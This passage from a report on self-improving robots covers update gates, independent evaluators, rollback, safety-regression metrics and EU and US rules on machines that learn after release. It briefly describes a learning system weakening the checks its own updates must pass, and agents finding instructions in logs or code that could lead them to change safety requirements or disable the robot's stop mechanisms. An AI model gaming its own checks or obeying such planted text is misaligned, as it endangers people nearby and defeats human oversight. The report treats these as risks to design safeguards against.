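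Retesting everything after every update could therefore exceed the budget for physical trials, and the trials themselves could hurt people. Zhou and colleagues propose selective reassessment. Testers work out which assumptions an update has broken, reuse the evidence that doesn't depend on them, and run new trials for the rest. In LWD, tests of whether the frozen vision-language backbone can tell a teapot from a jug might remain valid, but tests of pouring would not. It is hard to be more precise, because changes to a network's weights don't show which behaviours they affect.

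### Admitting only checked updates

Nguyen and colleagues propose five layers of protection for a humanoid that updates itself, with the cheapest checks first.

| Layer | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits how much one update can change | Small changes can add up |
| Verification gate | Tries the update in a simulator or learned world model | The model may not match the robot |
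| Monotonicity | Rejects updates that weaken protected safety skills | Small losses are expensive to detect |
| Alignment check | Compares the robot's goals with what people want | The check may miss a badly chosen goal |
| Human envelope | Lets people pause learning, restore an old version and lock parts | Somebody has to notice the problem |

The size of the trust region can depend on how uncertain the robot's world model is. If a technician replaces the gripper, the model's predictions about the new one are uncertain at first, so the gate allows only small corrections to the robot's grasp. The gate allows larger corrections as the robot gains experience and the predictions improve.

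The verification gate relies on an accurate model of the robot's body. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on "misevolution", which found that self-improving software agents can become less safe through changes to their model, memory, tools or workflows. They add changes to the body as a fifth route. If a joint has worn loose but the simulator still models it as tight, the gate checks the update against an outdated model of the robot.

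Monotonicity means that no protected safety score may fall from one version to the next. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces this. One obstacle is the amount of testing required. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000 episodes. Testers would need to run about 18,500 episodes of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. At four minutes an episode, that is more than 1,200 robot-hours per version.

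A looser rule is cheaper, but losses can accumulate. Under a rule like ROBO-COP's, which tolerates a ten-point drop per update, five updates could take a skill from 95% to 45%. Comparing every version with the same fixed baseline would prevent this. But a humanoid also has to forget things that are no longer true, such as how its old gripper behaved, so somebody must decide which skills to protect.

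Locking certain parts of the system reduces how much needs checking. Nguyen and colleagues favour keeping an understandable, physics-based component outside the learned policy. In one of their examples, a Unitree G1 humanoid used a template-based planner to choose footholds, while learned components adjusted them and controlled the body. The robot crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam 20 times without failing. But the rest of the system can still use a locked component in harmful ways. For example, a robot with a fixed, well-tested walking controller can still learn to walk towards someone while holding a knife.

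Stronger guarantees exist for some narrow kinds of update. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer that revises a system's models and control logic together with the mathematical proofs of their safety. The guarantee holds only if at least one candidate model is accurate, and it doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the procedure a robot uses to improve itself.

Zhou and colleagues also separate accepting an update, which means later versions build on it, from releasing it, which permits a robot to operate with it under particular conditions and safeguards. The maker of the hospital robot could accept a new way of lifting but release it only for practice with dummies. A good gate must also be able to reject every candidate. The Seldonian framework, a method for training models under stated constraints, allows training to end without a solution when there is too little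 evidence.

### An evaluator the learner cannot alter

A robot that improves itself may also revise the checks that its updates have to pass. Those checks could gradually become easier to pass without the robot becoming safer. Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator, with tests and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot change. The evaluator judges a new internal check by comparing robots updated under the old check with robots updated under the new one.

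Even secret tests can give inflated scores if the robot's developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each has a 100-episode test. The best score will average about 87%, purely by luck. If the company picks that version and advertises its score, it will overstate the robot's ability by about seven points. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fresh final test or a statistical correction. A fresh test is easier to interpret but takes more robot-hours.

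The evaluator also needs protection from software agents that help improve the robot. An agent that reads logs or edits code may find instructions in the text, and these must not authorize it to change the safety requirements or disable the means of stopping the robot.

The definition of an independent evaluator requires it to be outside the learning system, but not outside the company. A manufacturer could keep its tests hidden from the robot and still choose easy ones. For a robot that lifts patients, an outside body should hold at least some of the tests.

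### Rolling back, and measuring safety over time

An operator can reverse a bad update by restoring the previous weights, but only after somebody notices the problem, which may not happen until a robot has hurt someone. Suppose an update makes a robot injure someone in 1 of every 1,000 four-minute episodes. A fleet of 16 robots completes 240 episodes an hour, so the first injury would come after about four hours on average.

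The old version may no longer be safe either. Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring a policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If the robot's brakes have worn since the old version was tested, those tests didn't cover the old weights running with worn brakes. The robot also has to be in a state it can recover from when it switches controllers, so the switch can't happen while it is lifting a patient.

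To track such problems over a robot's lifetime, Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures. Three record how quickly a robot recovers after conditions change, how much useful work it loses in the meantime, and how far its old skills have declined from their best level. The fourth is the safety-regression rate:

σ = (number of versions outside the permitted region) / (number of versions).

The permitted region is the set of versions and updates that meet the robot's safety requirements. If 2 of 50 versions fall outside it, σ is 4%. But if the maker also releases 450 trivial updates that cause no problems, σ falls to 0.4%, even though the robot has done just as much harm. σ also doesn't account for how long each bad version was in use or how serious the violations were. The number of injuries and near misses per hour of operation would be harder to distort.

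Zhou and colleagues suggest reporting how often violations occur and how severe they are, and testing immediately after each update as well as at the end. They also suggest comparing a robot that keeps updating with one that doesn't, in both stable and changing conditions. If both robots get worse only when conditions change, the environment is probably the cause. If the updating robot also gets worse in stable conditions, the updates are the more likely cause.

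No benchmark tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the most important gap in the field, but they think researchers could build such a benchmark largely from existing parts. GaussGym can turn phone scans of a real workplace into a simulation, and Genie Sim 3.0 has automatically generated more than 100,000 test scenarios. The benchmark would also need controlled changes and a set of safety skills that must not decline.

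They find three further gaps in oversight. Robot-safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour stays the same after certification, there is no agreed way to audit a change in behaviour after it happens, and it is unclear who is responsible if a robot hurts someone through behaviour it developed by itself.

### How the law treats learning after release

Laws and official guidance have begun to address machines that change after sale, although much of the European law does not yet apply.

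| Rules | Approach to learning after release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers must control feedback loops, and changes fixed in advance need no new assessment | High-risk rules delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI additions due by August 2028 |
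| US medical-device law | The regulator can approve a plan for later changes along with the device | In force since December 2022 |
| US and European aviation guidance | It treats systems that have learned differently from those that go on learning | Not binding |

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing the system's future inputs. The hot stove effect is one way this could happen. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the maker documented them in advance at the first assessment.

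In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. The amendment delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show they complied weren't ready.

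Under the same regulation, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes most industrial robots. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 43 isn't among them, so the exception for changes fixed in advance may not apply to robots in the same form. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

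The amendments also created a category for "AI systems that learn from their environment". Organisations applying to assess high-risk AI must specify which such categories they want to assess. This could help regulators find qualified assessors for an adaptive insulin pump. The accompanying list of product categories no longer includes machinery, so a warehouse arm will depend on assessors under the Machinery Regulation.

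The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has explicit rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to the online guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Makers must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it. Changes to its settings or rules must not create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The regulation also requires a log of safety-software versions, kept for five years after each upload, which would help with audits.

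These limits suit a caged arm that stacks cartons, but they are harder to apply to a household humanoid that accepts any spoken instruction, because its "defined task" could be almost anything. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned in the factory and no longer changes. If it does, the rules apply to most new robots. If it doesn't, a maker may be able to avoid the rules by installing a new version each month instead of letting the robot update itself.

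### Plans approved in advance

American medical-device law offers a more practical model for planned updates. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had legal authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

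An insulin pump's maker might plan to retrain the pump's glucose prediction model every quarter, specifying in advance the data to be used and the minimum accuracy for each age group. This approach resembles the exception in the AI Act and lets the regulator judge the tests before seeing their results. It works less well for robots that discover new behaviour. In the RL token experiments, a plan could have limited the force on the Ethernet socket, but nobody could have listed the robot's push-and-wiggle technique in advance.

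Aviation authorities are more cautious. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which continues to change. A learned system can go through safety assurance before use, as other aircraft software does, while a learning system would need continuing assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained beforehand but not learning in operation. European lawmakers have also tied aviation rules more closely to the AI Act. Seven more articles of the aviation law now require regulators to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

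The distinction between learned and learning systems is clear for a neural network with frozen weights, but less clear for adaptive controllers. A regulator that asks only whether a system keeps learning could miss a danger like the X-15's, which came from controller gains that changed within a single flight.

### Whether to freeze or update

The argument for freezing a machine's policy is strongest when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Showing that a robot injures someone in fewer than one in a million four-minute episodes would take 200,000 robot-hours without an injury. No company will run such a test before release, but a thousand robots with the same policy could collect the evidence in 200 hours of ordinary work each. If the company changes the policy every day, those hours are split among many versions, and no single version has enough evidence.

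The argument for updating starts with known faults. Suppose a fleet of 16 robots has a fault that causes an injury in 1 of every 500 episodes, and engineers have a likely fix. Testing the fix for 200 robot-hours on two of the robots takes 100 hours. In that time, the other 14 complete 21,000 episodes and injure about 42 people. But if engineers released the fix untested and it made injuries ten times as frequent, the whole fleet would injure that many people in about nine hours.

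For a fault this serious, the company should stop the task and use all 16 robots to test the fix, ideally with dummies instead of people. The test would take 12.5 hours. Waymo made a similar choice when it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. A pause is much harder to accept when people depend on the machine, as they do on an insulin pump, and regulators may have to allow a fix with less evidence.

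Wear is a weaker reason to let a machine learn than changes that maintenance can't reverse, such as a new type of carton or a patient who moves differently after a stroke. A frozen policy doesn't adapt to worn gripper pads, but a technician can replace the pads and return the arm to the condition in which it passed its tests. If the policy learns to compensate instead, the arm operates with a combination of worn pads and altered policy that nobody has tested.

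The law can also give makers a bad reason to freeze their systems. If a type of high-risk system was on the market before the amended AI Act's new rules apply, a company can keep selling it without meeting those rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Cooley notes that such a change would bring the full obligations. A company might therefore put off a major repair to an old system with a known fault. Regulators could reduce this incentive by approving safety fixes quickly for limited release and setting a deadline for the remaining tests.

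Some changes need little delay. A robot can adjust its estimate of a carton's mass during a lift if testers have covered the full range of estimates and a separate filter limits the robot's force. But new weights for the policy of a robot that works close to people should wait for a scheduled release, and the schedule should keep each version in service long enough to show whether it is safe.
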